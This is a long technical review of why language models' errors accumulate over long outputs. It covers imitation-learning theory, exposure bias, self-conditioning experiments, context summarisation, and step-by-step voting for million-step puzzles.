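Kalai and colleagues list unusual prompts as a cause of error, as Razied would expect, but one of their cases suggests another cause. They asked DeepSeek-V3 how many D's there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. If the two models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, a lack of training examples was probably not the main problem. DeepSeek-R1 also wrote far more text before it answered, so in this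 case the longer output was more accurate.

### How abstaining changes the result

Neither paper concludes that false statements are inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". It never states a falsehood, but it is badly calibrated because people write many things that it never would. Under the theorem, a model can't be both calibrated and free of falsehoods, but only base models have to be calibrated.

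Further training can make a model less calibrated. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions as a base model and less so after reinforcement learning. Yet models still guess after such training. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" blames the persistence of hallucinations on the way developers score models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. The paper proposes stating a confidence target t in each question and subtracting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is 80% sure would then lose a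 point on average by answering, while one that is 95% sure would gain half a point.

Whether abstaining counts as success depends on which outputs the acceptable set includes. If it includes everything coherent and true, a model that only ever wrote "I don't know" would score perfectly and be useless. A model writing a biography can leave out a date it is unsure of, and the rest is still worth reading. But a proof with a missing step no longer proves its result, and a program with a missing function may not run, so a model that abstains on these tasks avoids a falsehood without completing the task.

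## What imitation-learning theory says about learning from correct examples only

Research on imitation learning, in which a system learns a task by copying an expert, led Razied to expect that language models would handle their own mistakes badly. A typical case is a car that learns to steer from recordings of a good driver. The driver stays in the middle of the lane, so the recordings never show how to get back from the edge. If a small steering error takes the car there, it has no example to follow, and its next error may be bigger.

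Text generation fits the same framework. The theory calls the situation at each step a state, the system's choice an action, and the rule for choosing actions a policy. For a language model, the state is the context, the action is the next token, the policy is the model, and the expert is the human writer. In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) use this mapping to show that next-token training is a form of behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning. Behaviour cloning fits a policy to the expert's recorded actions without having the policy choose actions during training.

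Text is a simpler environment than a road, because adding a token changes the context in a completely predictable way. But writers are less predictable than good drivers, so a model that chooses a different word from the recorded one has not necessarily made a mistake. The error bounds below are therefore useful for text only if an error means a token that no competent writer would have chosen there.

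### How a small error rate can cost T²ε

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of errors under behaviour cloning can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has T steps, a bad step costs at most 1, and the policy errs with average probability ε per step in the states that the expert visits. Then

expected extra cost ≤ T²ε

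The chance of making at least one error in T steps is at most Tε. After the first error, the policy may be in states that the expert never visited, so it might do badly at every remaining step, for a total loss of up to T. Multiplying these two bounds gives T²ε.

With ε = 0.0001 and T = 100, the bound is an average of one bad step per task. If errors did not affect later steps, the figure would be Tε, or 0.01. For T = 1,000, the bound is 100 and the figure without feedback is 0.1.

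Some policies do this badly. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the cost formula for an example from the earlier paper, and with a flawless expert the cost is exactly T²ε. A policy can reach this cost by making all its errors at the first step. An average error rate of 0.0001 over 100 steps allows a 1% chance of an error at step one and none afterwards. If that error spoils all 100 steps, the expected cost is 0.01 × 100 = 1.

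They also cite a formula that Kääriäinen derived in 2006 for predicting sequences. The same formula describes a model that should repeat one symbol forever. The model copies its own last symbol, but at each step it has probability ε of flipping to the other of two symbols. After one flip, every symbol is wrong until the next flip. With ε = 0.0001, the model writes on average about 0.5 wrong symbols in a run of 100, and about 47 in a run of 1,000.

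Under the compounding-error formula, such a model has a 99% chance of getting through 100 steps without an error. The quadratic bound also includes the worst possible damage in the remaining 1% of runs. If an error lasts five steps on average, as it did in the two-state chain with a 20% recovery rate, the expected number of wrong steps is only about 5Tε, or 0.05. The bound therefore describes the worst outcome that is possible despite low error on human text, but it doesn't show how a language model behaves after a mistake.

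### Asking the expert about the learner's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, that collects the missing examples:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, retrain on all of it, and go back to step 2.

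For chess commentary, the model would write until it reported a capture that never happened. A human would then write the next words, such as "Correction: the queen is still on d1".

The guarantee for a policy with error rate ε in the states it reaches itself is

expected extra cost ≤ uTε

where u is the most that one error can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. To prove it, they replace the expert with the policy one step at a time. Each replacement matters only if the two choose differently, which happens with average probability ε, and it then adds at most u.

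With the earlier numbers, u = 5 gives a cost of 0.05, while u = 100 gives 1, the same as behaviour cloning. DAgger therefore restores linear growth in cost only if the expert could recover from any single error in a number of steps that doesn't grow with T. In commentary, one sentence can usually retract a false report of a capture. But even an expert may be unable to undo a payment to the wrong account or recover a deleted file, and if the text must be flawless, no correction can make up for an error.

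The policy must also be able to learn what the expert teaches. In the full theorem, ε is the error rate of the best available policy on all the states that DAgger has collected, so DAgger helps little if the model is too small to learn both the task and how to recover from mistakes. In experiments, DAgger beat earlier methods at steering a kart in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

### When log loss avoids the growth

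The quadratic bound seemed to show that learning from recorded demonstrations was much worse than asking the expert. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the gap is smaller if training uses log loss, as next-token training does. Their simplest theorem covers an expert who always takes the same action in the same state. With probability at least 1−δ,

expected reward lost ≤ 8R × log(2M/δ) / N

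Here N is the number of complete demonstrations, M is the number of candidate models that training chooses among, and R is the highest total reward for a task. The length T does not appear.

For example, take a million candidate models, 100,000 demonstrations, and a reward of 1 for a correct output and 0 for any other. With 99% confidence, the trained model's success rate is at most 0.15 percentage points below the expert's, whether the outputs are 100 or 100,000 tokens long.

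The proof counts sequences in which the model disagrees with the expert at least once, rather than individual errors. The two produce identical text until they first disagree, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whether we follow the expert's text or the model's. We can therefore estimate that chance from the expert's demonstrations alone.

This is consistent with the quadratic bound, which takes ε as given. In the example, the conditional error rates over a whole output add up to at most about 0.0015, which averages to 15 errors per million tokens for outputs of 100 tokens and 15 per billion for outputs of 100,000. Longer demonstrations contain more tokens to learn from, so the error rate can fall as the task gets longer. LeCun's formula predicts exponential decay because it holds that rate fixed.

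The theorem has several conditions:

- One of the candidate models must match the expert exactly.
- The same parameters must serve every step. With separate parameters for each step, M grows so fast with T that the bound grows too.
- The total reward must have a fixed limit. If every token can earn a reward, R is proportional to T and the loss grows linearly.
- The demonstrations must be as long as the outputs. A model trained on 1,000-token proofs gets no guarantee for proofs of 100,000 tokens.

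Human writers can continue the same text in different ways, and Foster and colleagues prove a weaker result for experts who choose at random. In the worst case, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of demonstrations, so halving the loss takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. The loss still does not depend on the sequence length T if the total reward has a fixed limit.

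They also prove that, without further assumptions, no interactive method can beat these guarantees for every set of candidate models. This weakens the case for DAgger, but they construct an exception. In a two-step task, the expert's first action follows a very complicated rule, but the second is easy to learn. A learner that can ask the expert for help gives up on copying the first action and learns to correct the result, which takes only a few attempts. Without help, the number of demonstrations it needs grows with the complexity of the first rule. They call the example "somewhat contrived", but it shows that learning to repair a mistake can be far easier than learning to avoid it.

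Their experiments match the theory best on the tasks least like writing. When they varied the length from 50 to 500 steps, the gap between the learner and the expert stayed about the same in a walking simulation and shrank slightly in an Atari game. They also trained a small transformer to close brackets in the right order, for example by completing "([" with "])". With a fixed number of demonstrations, its gap grew with length. They attribute this to longer strings requiring a more complex model, and support the explanation with a rough measure of complexity based on the size of the expert network's weights. That is plausible, but many long writing tasks are also more complex than short ones, so the absence of T from the formula may not help much in practice.

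This guarantee, like the one from Pinsker's inequality, requires a model's distribution over whole texts to be very close to the expert's. Chinchilla's excess loss is far too large for that.

### When no available model matches the expert

Part of Chinchilla's excess loss comes from its limited size, so more data would not remove it. No setting of its parameters reproduces human text exactly, which statisticians call misspecification. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that under misspecification, next-token training can fail in a way that does get worse with length.

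They compare two distributions over whole texts, p and q, using the squared Hellinger distance, which is the sum of (√q(x) − √p(x))² over all texts x. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have no texts in common. Ideally, training would find a model whose distance from the expert is at most C times that of the best candidate, for some fixed C. They prove that next-token training cannot guarantee this, because in some cases C must grow at least in proportion to T, even with unlimited data.

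Two hypothetical candidate models show how this can happen. Suppose each prompt has exactly one correct output. The first, the rare-failure model, writes it perfectly except on one prompt in 10,000, where it gives each correct token a probability of 0.7%, or e^−5. The second, the steady-error model, gives each correct token a probability of 99.96% on every prompt.

| | Rare-failure model | Steady-error model |
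|---|---|---|
| Log loss per token, in nats | 0.0005 | 0.0004 |
| Flawless outputs at 1,000 tokens | 99.99% | 67% |
| Flawless outputs at 10,000 tokens | 99.99% | 1.8% |

Next-token training selects the steady-error model because its loss is lower. The other candidate fails confidently at every token of the bad prompt, and the log loss from those failures outweighs the loss from a small error rate everywhere else. The selected model's chance of producing a fully correct output then falls with length exactly as LeCun's formula predicts, although training could have selected the candidate whose chance hardly falls at all.

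Rohatgi and colleagues also find that a better training method could, in principle, avoid this. A known statistical method keeps C constant at any length by comparing candidate models with one another on whole sequences, but it is impractical for large models. They also prove that for any method based on a sum of token-by-token losses, C grows at least in proportion to T in the worst case. For one simple class of models, a standard cryptographic assumption implies that no efficient algorithm can do much better.

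The theorem about token-by-token losses is weaker than it sounds. It concerns the ratio of the learned model's distance from the expert to the best candidate's distance, and in the example that proves it, the best candidate's distance is 2^−T for a sequence of T tokens. At 100 tokens, even 100 times that distance is far too small to notice. The example also uses separate parameters for every step, unlike a transformer. The result for ordinary log loss is more relevant, because there the best candidate can be noticeably far from the expert.

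| Result | Main assumptions | Fit with language models |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of up to T²ε (Ross and Bagnell) | Error rate ε on the expert's states, nothing known about other states | Applies as a worst case |
| Cost of up to uTε with DAgger (Ross and colleagues) | An expert labels the learner's states, and one error costs at most u | Good for text that can be revised, poor for irreversible actions |
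| No growth with length (Foster and colleagues) | A candidate matches the expert, steps share parameters, total reward is limited | Parameters are shared and pass-or-fail tasks limit the reward, but an exact match is unrealistic |
| Distance up to about T times the best candidate's (Rohatgi and colleagues) | No candidate matches the expert | Realistic for base models, but a worst case |

Imitation does not make growing error inevitable, but the theorem that rules out such growth assumes an exact match that base models probably do not achieve.

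### Excess error in GPT-2

Arora and colleagues tried to measure where an early model's error fell between Tε and T²ε. They gave the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 the first 50 tokens of each of 20,000 Wikipedia passages and let it continue to a length of at most 512 tokens. The true probabilities of human text are unknown, so they used a second GPT-2, which they had trained further on Wikipedia, as the expert.

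They measured error as the divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities, first on human-written contexts and then on contexts written by the smaller model. Excess error is the percentage by which the second total exceeds the first, so a model without exposure bias would score zero.

| Way of choosing tokens | Excess error |
|---|---|
| Always the most probable token | 61% |
| Beam search, which tracks the five best continuations | 70% |
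| Sampling at temperature 1 | 39% |
| Sampling at temperature 1.2 | 25% |
| Top-k sampling, k = 100 | 35% |
| Top-p sampling, p = 0.94 | 49% |

The excess percentage grew almost linearly with length, so the total grew faster than length, at a rate Arora and colleagues describe as near-quadratic. But at 512 tokens, GPT-2's measured totals were only 1.2 to 1.7 times the linear bound, which is much closer to no accumulation than to the worst case, a quadratic bound 512 times the linear one.

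The choice of expert is another limitation. A fine-tuned GPT-2 may itself give poor probabilities after a strange passage, and sampling at temperature 1.2 had the lowest excess error even though it makes unlikely tokens more common. Still, the measurements show that a model trained only on human-written contexts makes larger errors when it continues its own text than when it continues human text. Perplexity is a poor measure of this difference because it correlated almost perfectly with the error per step on human text (0.9997), but only moderately with the error per step on the model's own text (0.40).

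These results are for a small base model now of historical interest. Even at the time, researchers disagreed about how much exposure bias mattered. He and colleagues had argued in 2019 that language models can recover from errors by themselves.

### Whether the cure needs an impossible dataset

Razied's proposed solution, which resembled DAgger, was to build a dataset of mistakes and corrections many times bigger than the internet. This would mean inserting a language model's continuations into all the physics books ever written and having people write the corrections. When another commenter suggested that 50,000 varied corrections might be enough, Razied replied that a model can go wrong in too many ways for a small sample to work.

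DAgger collects only the states that the current policy reaches, so it does not need examples of every possible mistake. With limited data, its general guarantee requires on the order of u²T² × log(1/δ) texts. Ignoring unknown constants, this is about 115 million texts, or 115 billion tokens, for u = 5, T = 1,000 and δ = 1%. That is about a twelfth of Chinchilla's training data, but far too much for people to correct by hand. At T = 10,000, the figure is about 115 trillion tokens, or about 80 times Chinchilla's data. The guarantee also assumes a mathematically convenient loss, and Ross and colleagues expect that a finer analysis could reduce the number of texts. The theory therefore supports Razied's worry about human labour more clearly than the claim about size.

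Developers have since found ways to train on such contexts without human corrections. In reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs, the model writes several answers to each question, a program checks them, and training makes the tokens of the successful answers more likely. The model writes everything after the prompt, including any mistakes, and finds corrections by trial and error. If an answer contains a wrong step, then "wait, that can't be right", and finally the correct result, training reinforces the correction in the context where the model needed it.

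*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek, 2025) tested this on a base model without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. Automatic rules rewarded correct answers and the required format. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and its answers became much longer during training. The result shows that a human-written dataset of corrections was unnecessary for this kind of task, but it doesn't refute Razied's argument, which was about learning by pure imitation. The result also fits the finding by Sinha and colleagues that reasoning models largely avoid self-conditioning.

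Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check for success, and no program can do this reliably for a novel or a historical argument. Rewarding the final answer can also reinforce faulty reasoning that happened to lead to a correct one. If the model never recovers from a certain mistake in its training attempts, there is no successful correction to reinforce. It is also hard to tell from a single score for a long answer which of its thousands of tokens mattered.

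On-policy distillation gives feedback on every token. A smaller student model writes an answer, and a stronger teacher model supplies next-token probabilities at each point in the student's text. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This is DAgger with a language model in place of the human expert, so labelling another million contexts takes only computing time. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning on a model with 8 billion parameters. The model had scored 55.0% on the same competition after ordinary distillation, in which a student learns from text the teacher has written. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% and took 1,800.

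Access to a teacher's probabilities is not enough by itself. Rohatgi and colleagues analyse a method that mixes these probabilities into the student's during training, but only on text that the teacher wrote. Their guarantee still gets worse in proportion to length. On-policy distillation uses the teacher's probabilities on text that the student wrote, but it relies on a teacher that can continue correctly after the student's mistakes. If the teacher would also continue as if the false capture had happened, the student learns to do the same. The strongest model has no stronger teacher to learn from, so its developers must give it the ability to recover in some other way.

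Researchers can also put mistakes into the original training text. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Ye, Xu and colleagues trained models from scratch on synthetic school maths problems whose solutions included wrong steps, each followed immediately by a correction. These models solved more problems than models trained on the same amount of error-free text, while still writing one token at a time and without a second prompt to check their work. Because the problems were synthetic, a program could produce the errors and corrections in any quantity.

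The model did not write the contexts in this data, but that is not a problem if the inserted errors resemble the ones it will make. A program can easily produce a wrong step in a school maths problem, but it is much harder to produce a realistic flawed lemma in a new proof, or a design decision that causes trouble only 50,000 tokens later, together with the right way to recover from it.

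## Controlled tests of error rates over many steps

Theory does not settle what a trained model does after hundreds of steps, or after its first mistake. Since 2025, several groups have measured this on artificial tasks with many very easy steps, such as adding one number to a running total. Each step has a single right answer, so a program can find exactly where a model goes wrong. Researchers can then check whether the conditional error rate rises, falls, or stays constant as the compounding-error formula assumes.

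### A running sum with the plan supplied

A model may fail a long task because it doesn't know what to do or because it makes a mistake while doing it. In September 2025, Sinha and colleagues published a test that leaves only the second possibility, because the prompt supplies all the knowledge and the whole plan. They gave each model a dictionary that assigns whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At every turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number, add it to the running total and report the new total. If the total is 40 and "apple" is worth −15, the right reply is 25.

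The test covered seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which were told to answer without writing out intermediate steps. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the share of runs without a mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that drop, which is hard to reconcile with a nearly perfect first turn. Accuracy on individual turns did fall as the runs went on. Larger models lasted for many more turns, even though the smaller ones could already do a single turn.

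A turn counts as accurate in this test if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. The average therefore includes runs that already contain errors, so accuracy could fall because either the longer context or the errors in it make the task harder.

### Context length and self-conditioning

To separate the two causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with invented ones, controlled how many of these were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If every invented reply is right, any loss of accuracy since the first turn must come from the length of the context. If accuracy falls further as more of the replies are wrong, the errors caused the further loss. This effect, in which a model's error rate rises when its context contains its own earlier errors, is called self-conditioning.

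They found that both length and self-conditioning reduced accuracy. After a flawless history, models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, but larger models lost less accuracy. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect. These models still got worse as the share of wrong replies in the history rose. Greater size therefore largely removed the effect of length, at least up to 100 turns, but not self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning and the useful ability to learn from examples in a prompt both come from predicting the most likely continuation, which after a list of wrong sums may well be another wrong sum.

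Self-conditioning cannot explain why flawless runs are rare, though, because a model's context contains no errors to imitate until it makes its first one. The chance of a flawless run depends only on the error rate after correct histories, which was close to zero for the three large models even at turn 100. After the first error, self-conditioning makes further errors more likely. This supports Razied's worry that models continue badly from their own mistakes, but it is a different problem from the one in LeCun's formula.

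### What thinking changes

The Qwen3 models can also run as reasoning models, with thinking enabled. In this mode they showed no self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier reply in the context was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning rewards success, so it may weaken the habit of continuing a pattern. The software also deletes the working from earlier turns, so the model approaches each turn afresh. In the working the researchers inspected, the models did not refer to their earlier answers.

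Removing history can help by itself, even when a model doesn't use thinking. Gemma3-12B, tested without thinking, lasted longer when the researchers kept only the most recent turns in its context, and shorter windows worked better. But this works only because the latest total contains everything the model needs from the past.

Two prompting remedies were less effective. Prompting ordinary models to write out their working did not remove self-conditioning. Telling models to recheck the total at every turn helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the checks used up the context window and accuracy later collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing from rechecking because they often made new mistakes in the check.

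Thinking also increased the number of steps a model could execute in a single reply. The test gave the model all the words at once and measured the longest list it could sum correctly at least 80% of the time. Without thinking, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not sum more than six words. The table shows the results for four models with thinking. Its last column gives the constant error rate per step that the horizon formula implies for each length.

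| Model, as tested in September 2025 | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Equivalent error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 steps | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 steps | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 steps | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 steps | 1 in 540 |

Only the final sum counted, so a model could make an error in its working and correct it without penalty. The last column is therefore closer to a rate of uncorrected errors than of all errors.

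The paper notes that doing well on the running sum is necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks, where the number of steps depends on the plan and several plans may be correct. It also notes that the results describe current models and might change with training on the task.

The single-reply test is also limited because a transformer could in theory add a whole list in parallel, so a future model might pass without executing any steps in sequence. The researchers therefore repeated the test with chains of 2 × 2 matrices to multiply, a task that theorists generally believe has no such shortcut. The models could not multiply even two matrices without thinking, but managed substantially longer chains with it.

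### Accuracy that falls faster than an exponential

Models with thinking have their own limits. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude 4 Sonnet and two Gemini 2.5 models on three repetitive tasks, with all tools switched off:

- replacing every letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet
- adding two numbers with the same number of digits
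- multiplying two strings of Pauli operators, symbols from quantum mechanics that follow a small multiplication table

The researchers counted an answer as correct only if every symbol was right. They measured how accuracy changed with string length and compared it with the exponential curve that independent errors at a constant rate would produce. They rejected the exponential for all 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy stayed high on short strings and then fell more steeply than an exponential. The length at which it fell ranged from about 7 to 344 symbols across the combinations.

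They call this an "accuracy cliff", though the term fits some of their curves better than others. The next table compares the shallowest and steepest of their fitted curves with an exponential that reaches 50% at the same length.

| | At half that length | At that length | At twice that length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant error rate | 71% | 50% | 25% |
| Mildest fitted curve | 73% | 50% | 18% |
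| Steepest fitted curve | 89% | 50% | Under 0.1% |

Differences in difficulty between problems would make a curve fall more slowly than an exponential, so they cannot explain one that falls faster. The error rate per symbol must be higher for longer strings. But the experiment varies the length of the whole problem, so it doesn't show whether later symbols are wrong more often or every symbol gets harder. The models also answered ten problems in each reply, so they wrote about ten times as much as the string lengths suggest.

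Hou and colleagues argue that limited context cannot be the main cause, since the strings are far shorter than the models' context windows. But this rules out only a full window, and Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy can fall with length well before the window is full. Hou and colleagues also reproduce the cliff with a model borrowed from the physics of magnets, but only by assuming that each added symbol interferes with all the others at full strength. They do not determine the true mechanism.

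Gemini 2.5 Pro could handle longer Pauli strings when the researchers cut them into pieces, prompted it separately for each piece and then had it join the results. The length at which its accuracy fell to 50% rose from about 80 symbols to 136 with two pieces and 155 with three. If the error rate per symbol were constant, cutting the string would make no difference, because the chance of getting every symbol right would be the same product. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash lost much of the benefit because, even when all its pieces were right, it joined them correctly only 82% of the time with two pieces and 76% with three.

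Splitting a task seems to help mainly when the pieces don't share a context. When Sinha and colleagues spread a fixed number of additions over more, smaller turns of one conversation, Qwen3-32B did worse.

### Later parts of longer outputs

*LongProc* (Ye, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models, mostly from 2024, on six procedures with outputs of up to about 500, 2,000 and 8,000 tokens. As outputs got longer, GPT-4o's average score fell from 94.8 to 83.4 to 38.1, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 89.2 to 79.4 to 54.0. These scores are out of date, but the test's design helps separate the causes of the decline.

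In one procedure, the model traces a route through a list of cities. Every city has exactly one onward connection, so the model never has to choose. An answer counts as correct only if the whole route is right. The table compares the scores with those expected if the error rate per token stayed the same as on the shortest routes.

| | 500 tokens | 2,000 tokens: predicted | Observed | 5,800 tokens: predicted | Observed |
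|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 92% | 77% | 79% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70% | 24% | 1% | 2% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97% | 89% | 96% | 70% | 81% |

Two of the three models did worse than predicted and one did better. With 100 problems per length, a difference of a few points could be due to chance, particularly in the first column. The list of cities also grew from about 1,200 tokens to 12,000, so the problems with longer routes also had input that was harder to read.

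Ye and colleagues then divided the longest outputs of two procedures into four parts and gave models the correct text up to the start of each part. They still did worse on the later parts. Self-conditioning cannot be the reason, because the text given to the models contained no errors. This is direct evidence that the conditional error rate rises along the output.

### Three error rates in one run

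The error rate can also rise for one part of a task but not another. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with thinking off, a ledger of 400 records, one per message. Each record had a code, two numbers and a random token. The model had to say how many records it had processed, copy the code and the token, and add the two numbers. If the code had appeared before, the model had to flag the record as a duplicate instead. The table gives the error rate for each of three components, over 20 runs on one machine.

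| Component | Steps up to 200 | Steps after 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a duplicate (first errors only) | 0.19% | 1.1% |
| Counting the records | 0% | 0% |
| Copying the code and adding | 0.4–0.5% | 0.4–0.5% |

If the error rate stayed at 0.19% per step, the chance of completing 400 steps without a duplicate error would be 47%. With the higher rate in the second half, it is about 7%.

At least part of the rise in errors occurred because duplicates became harder to recognise as the model had more to remember. When the original record was only 5 or 40 steps back, the model missed no more duplicates late in the run than early. The extra errors were missed duplicates of records 150 or 300 steps back, which could only occur later in the run, and false alarms, which rose from 1 of about 3,900 new codes in the first half to 39 of about 3,700 in the second.

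Larger models again had lower error rates. After step 173, the rate of first duplicate errors was 1.3% for the 8-billion-parameter model, 0.16% for the 14-billion model and 0.05% for the 32-billion model, though the last figure is based on only two errors.

Serval then put a block of irrelevant prose before each record. The counter, which had never failed without the block, failed in all 20 runs, while copying and adding hardly changed. Including a list of the codes seen so far reduced duplicate errors by about three quarters, but it also made the counter fail in all 20 runs.

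In another test, Serval set the model's own count to ten above the true number once, around step 100. The model kept counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When an accurate reminder of the count preceded every later message, the model returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs.

Repeated reminders also prevented errors in the runs with irrelevant prose. The counter failed in none of 20 runs with reminders, 15 without them, and 19 when neutral text of the same length replaced them. A single reminder after the first error was much less reliable. In 15 such runs, the count stayed correct to the end in four, recovered but later failed again in four, and never recovered in five.

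A program supplied these reminders, so the experiment shows that the model can use a correct count, but not that it can work one out itself. The experiment also covers only one model family, run without thinking. Sinha and colleagues had found errors in a running sum where this counter stays correct, probably because each step of the sum requires a lookup and a harder addition.

### Keeping the context short

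If long contexts cause errors, a system can replace the older text with a short summary. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (Cao and Xie, 2026) tested this with a small reasoning model of 1.5 billion parameters. Each prompt contained 64 multiplications, such as a three-digit number times a two-digit one. The problems don't depend on one another, and the later ones are no harder than the earlier ones.

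When the model worked through the list uninterrupted, its accuracy fell from about 80% to below 5% on the last problems. In the other conditions, the researchers stopped it after every 2,048 tokens, replaced its work with at most 256 tokens, and let it continue.

| What the model kept | Correct answers over all 64 problems |
|---|---|
| Everything | 46.9% |
| The last 256 tokens | 74.0% |
| A summary by an untrained model, plus the last 128 tokens | 72.9% |
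| A summary by a trained model, plus the last 128 tokens | 82.2% |
| An exact progress note written by a program, plus the last 128 tokens | 87.5% |

Unanswered problems counted as wrong, but this explains only part of the fall. In a related test, the model reached problems 57 to 63 in 53% of its first attempts, and only 7% of the answers it gave to them were right. Cao and Xie attribute the fall to the length of the context. But the context also contained the model's own earlier mistakes, so self-conditioning might have contributed.

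In training, the summariser was rewarded for summaries after which the solving model predicted nearly the same next tokens as it did after the full text. This requires neither correct answers nor a stronger model, but the solver must be reliable while its context is still short, because its own early behaviour serves as the standard.

The method also helped on harder problems, though less. On a budget of 32,000 tokens, a model with 4 billion parameters solved 53.4% of problems from the 2024 to 2026 AIME competitions when working without interruption, 59.6% with untrained summaries and 61.1% with trained ones. With 128,000 tokens, it solved 63.3% with trained summaries, about ten points more than when working without interruption.

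A poor summary can do more harm than a long context. On Futoshiki, a puzzle in which the solver fills a grid with numbers, untrained summaries lowered accuracy from 45.2% to 34.2%, while trained ones raised it to 46.1%. Keeping only the most recent text can also lose needed information. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes to set places, the remaining text often left out where those places were. Cao and Xie tested only small solvers, which have more trouble with long contexts than large ones.

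### A million steps with a vote on each

The most extreme way to shorten the context is to start a new one at every step. In November 2025, Meyerson and colleagues reported that a language model had solved a million-step Towers of Hanoi puzzle with no errors. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) describes Meyerson and colleagues' method and tests a very similar one. In the puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is just over a million for 20 disks.

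The method splits the task into single moves. Each call gives the model the rules, the strategy and the current position, and the model returns one move and the resulting position. A program then puts that position into a new call. Nothing else carries over, so the context doesn't grow, and the only earlier errors it can contain are errors in the position, which later calls cannot correct.

Meyerson and colleagues therefore had the model vote on each move. The program repeats the same call until one answer is k votes ahead of every other, and it discards replies that look suspicious. Suppose a single reply is right with probability p, replies are independent, and all the wrong replies agree with one another, which is the worst case. Then

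P(wrong answer wins) = 1 / (1 + (p/(1−p))^k)

| Error rate of a single reply | After voting with a lead of 3 | With a lead of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 970,000 | 1 in 940 billion |
| 8% | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 2.3 million |
| 40% | 23% | 8% |
| 60% | 77% | 92% |

At an error rate of 1% per move, a model has almost no chance of making a million moves correctly without voting. If a move must lead by four votes to be accepted, the chance is about 99%. Each extra vote in the required lead makes an error 99 times rarer, so the lead needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of moves. The compounding-error formula still applies, but it uses the error rate of the vote, which developers can make as small as the task needs.

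Voting requires more computation. Requiring a lead of four takes at least four calls per move, or more than four million for the whole puzzle. In one of Pushkin and Abbé's own tests, on a puzzle of 143 moves, voting with a lead of three roughly tripled the number of tokens, from 315,000 to 970,000.

Much of the work also happened outside the model. In Pushkin and Abbé's version, people supply the best strategy, and software divides the task, passes the puzzle's position from one step to the next and counts the votes. An ordinary program could also solve the puzzle by itself. The million-step run is good evidence that a system built from unreliable model calls can be reliable over a very long sequence if someone can divide the task into small steps with one right answer each, but it doesn't show that a model could find such a division for a software project.

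### Steps on which voting fails

Voting helps only if the right answer is the most common one. In the tests that Pushkin and Abbé published in March 2026, this was true for OpenAI's o4-mini on Towers of Hanoi, where its error rate was at most 8% at every move with up to 12 disks. It was not always true on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of n pieces swap places in (n+1)² − 1 moves. Most moves had an error rate near zero, but with 12 or more pieces a side, a few had rates above 50%. On those moves, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

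On the difficult moves, o4-mini typically chose the right move but left out one red piece when copying a long row of them. Other models failed at largely different moves, so voting across several models might fix some of these errors. A single move that the model consistently gets wrong is enough to ruin every run, but an average error rate hides it.

To fix this, Pushkin and Abbé give the model slightly more context at those moves. Their method, LEAD, first collects several independent votes and accepts the answer if they all agree. Otherwise the model plans eight moves ahead, starting both from the current position and from the one before it. The program discards plans that contradict the moves already made and chooses the next move by a vote among the rest.

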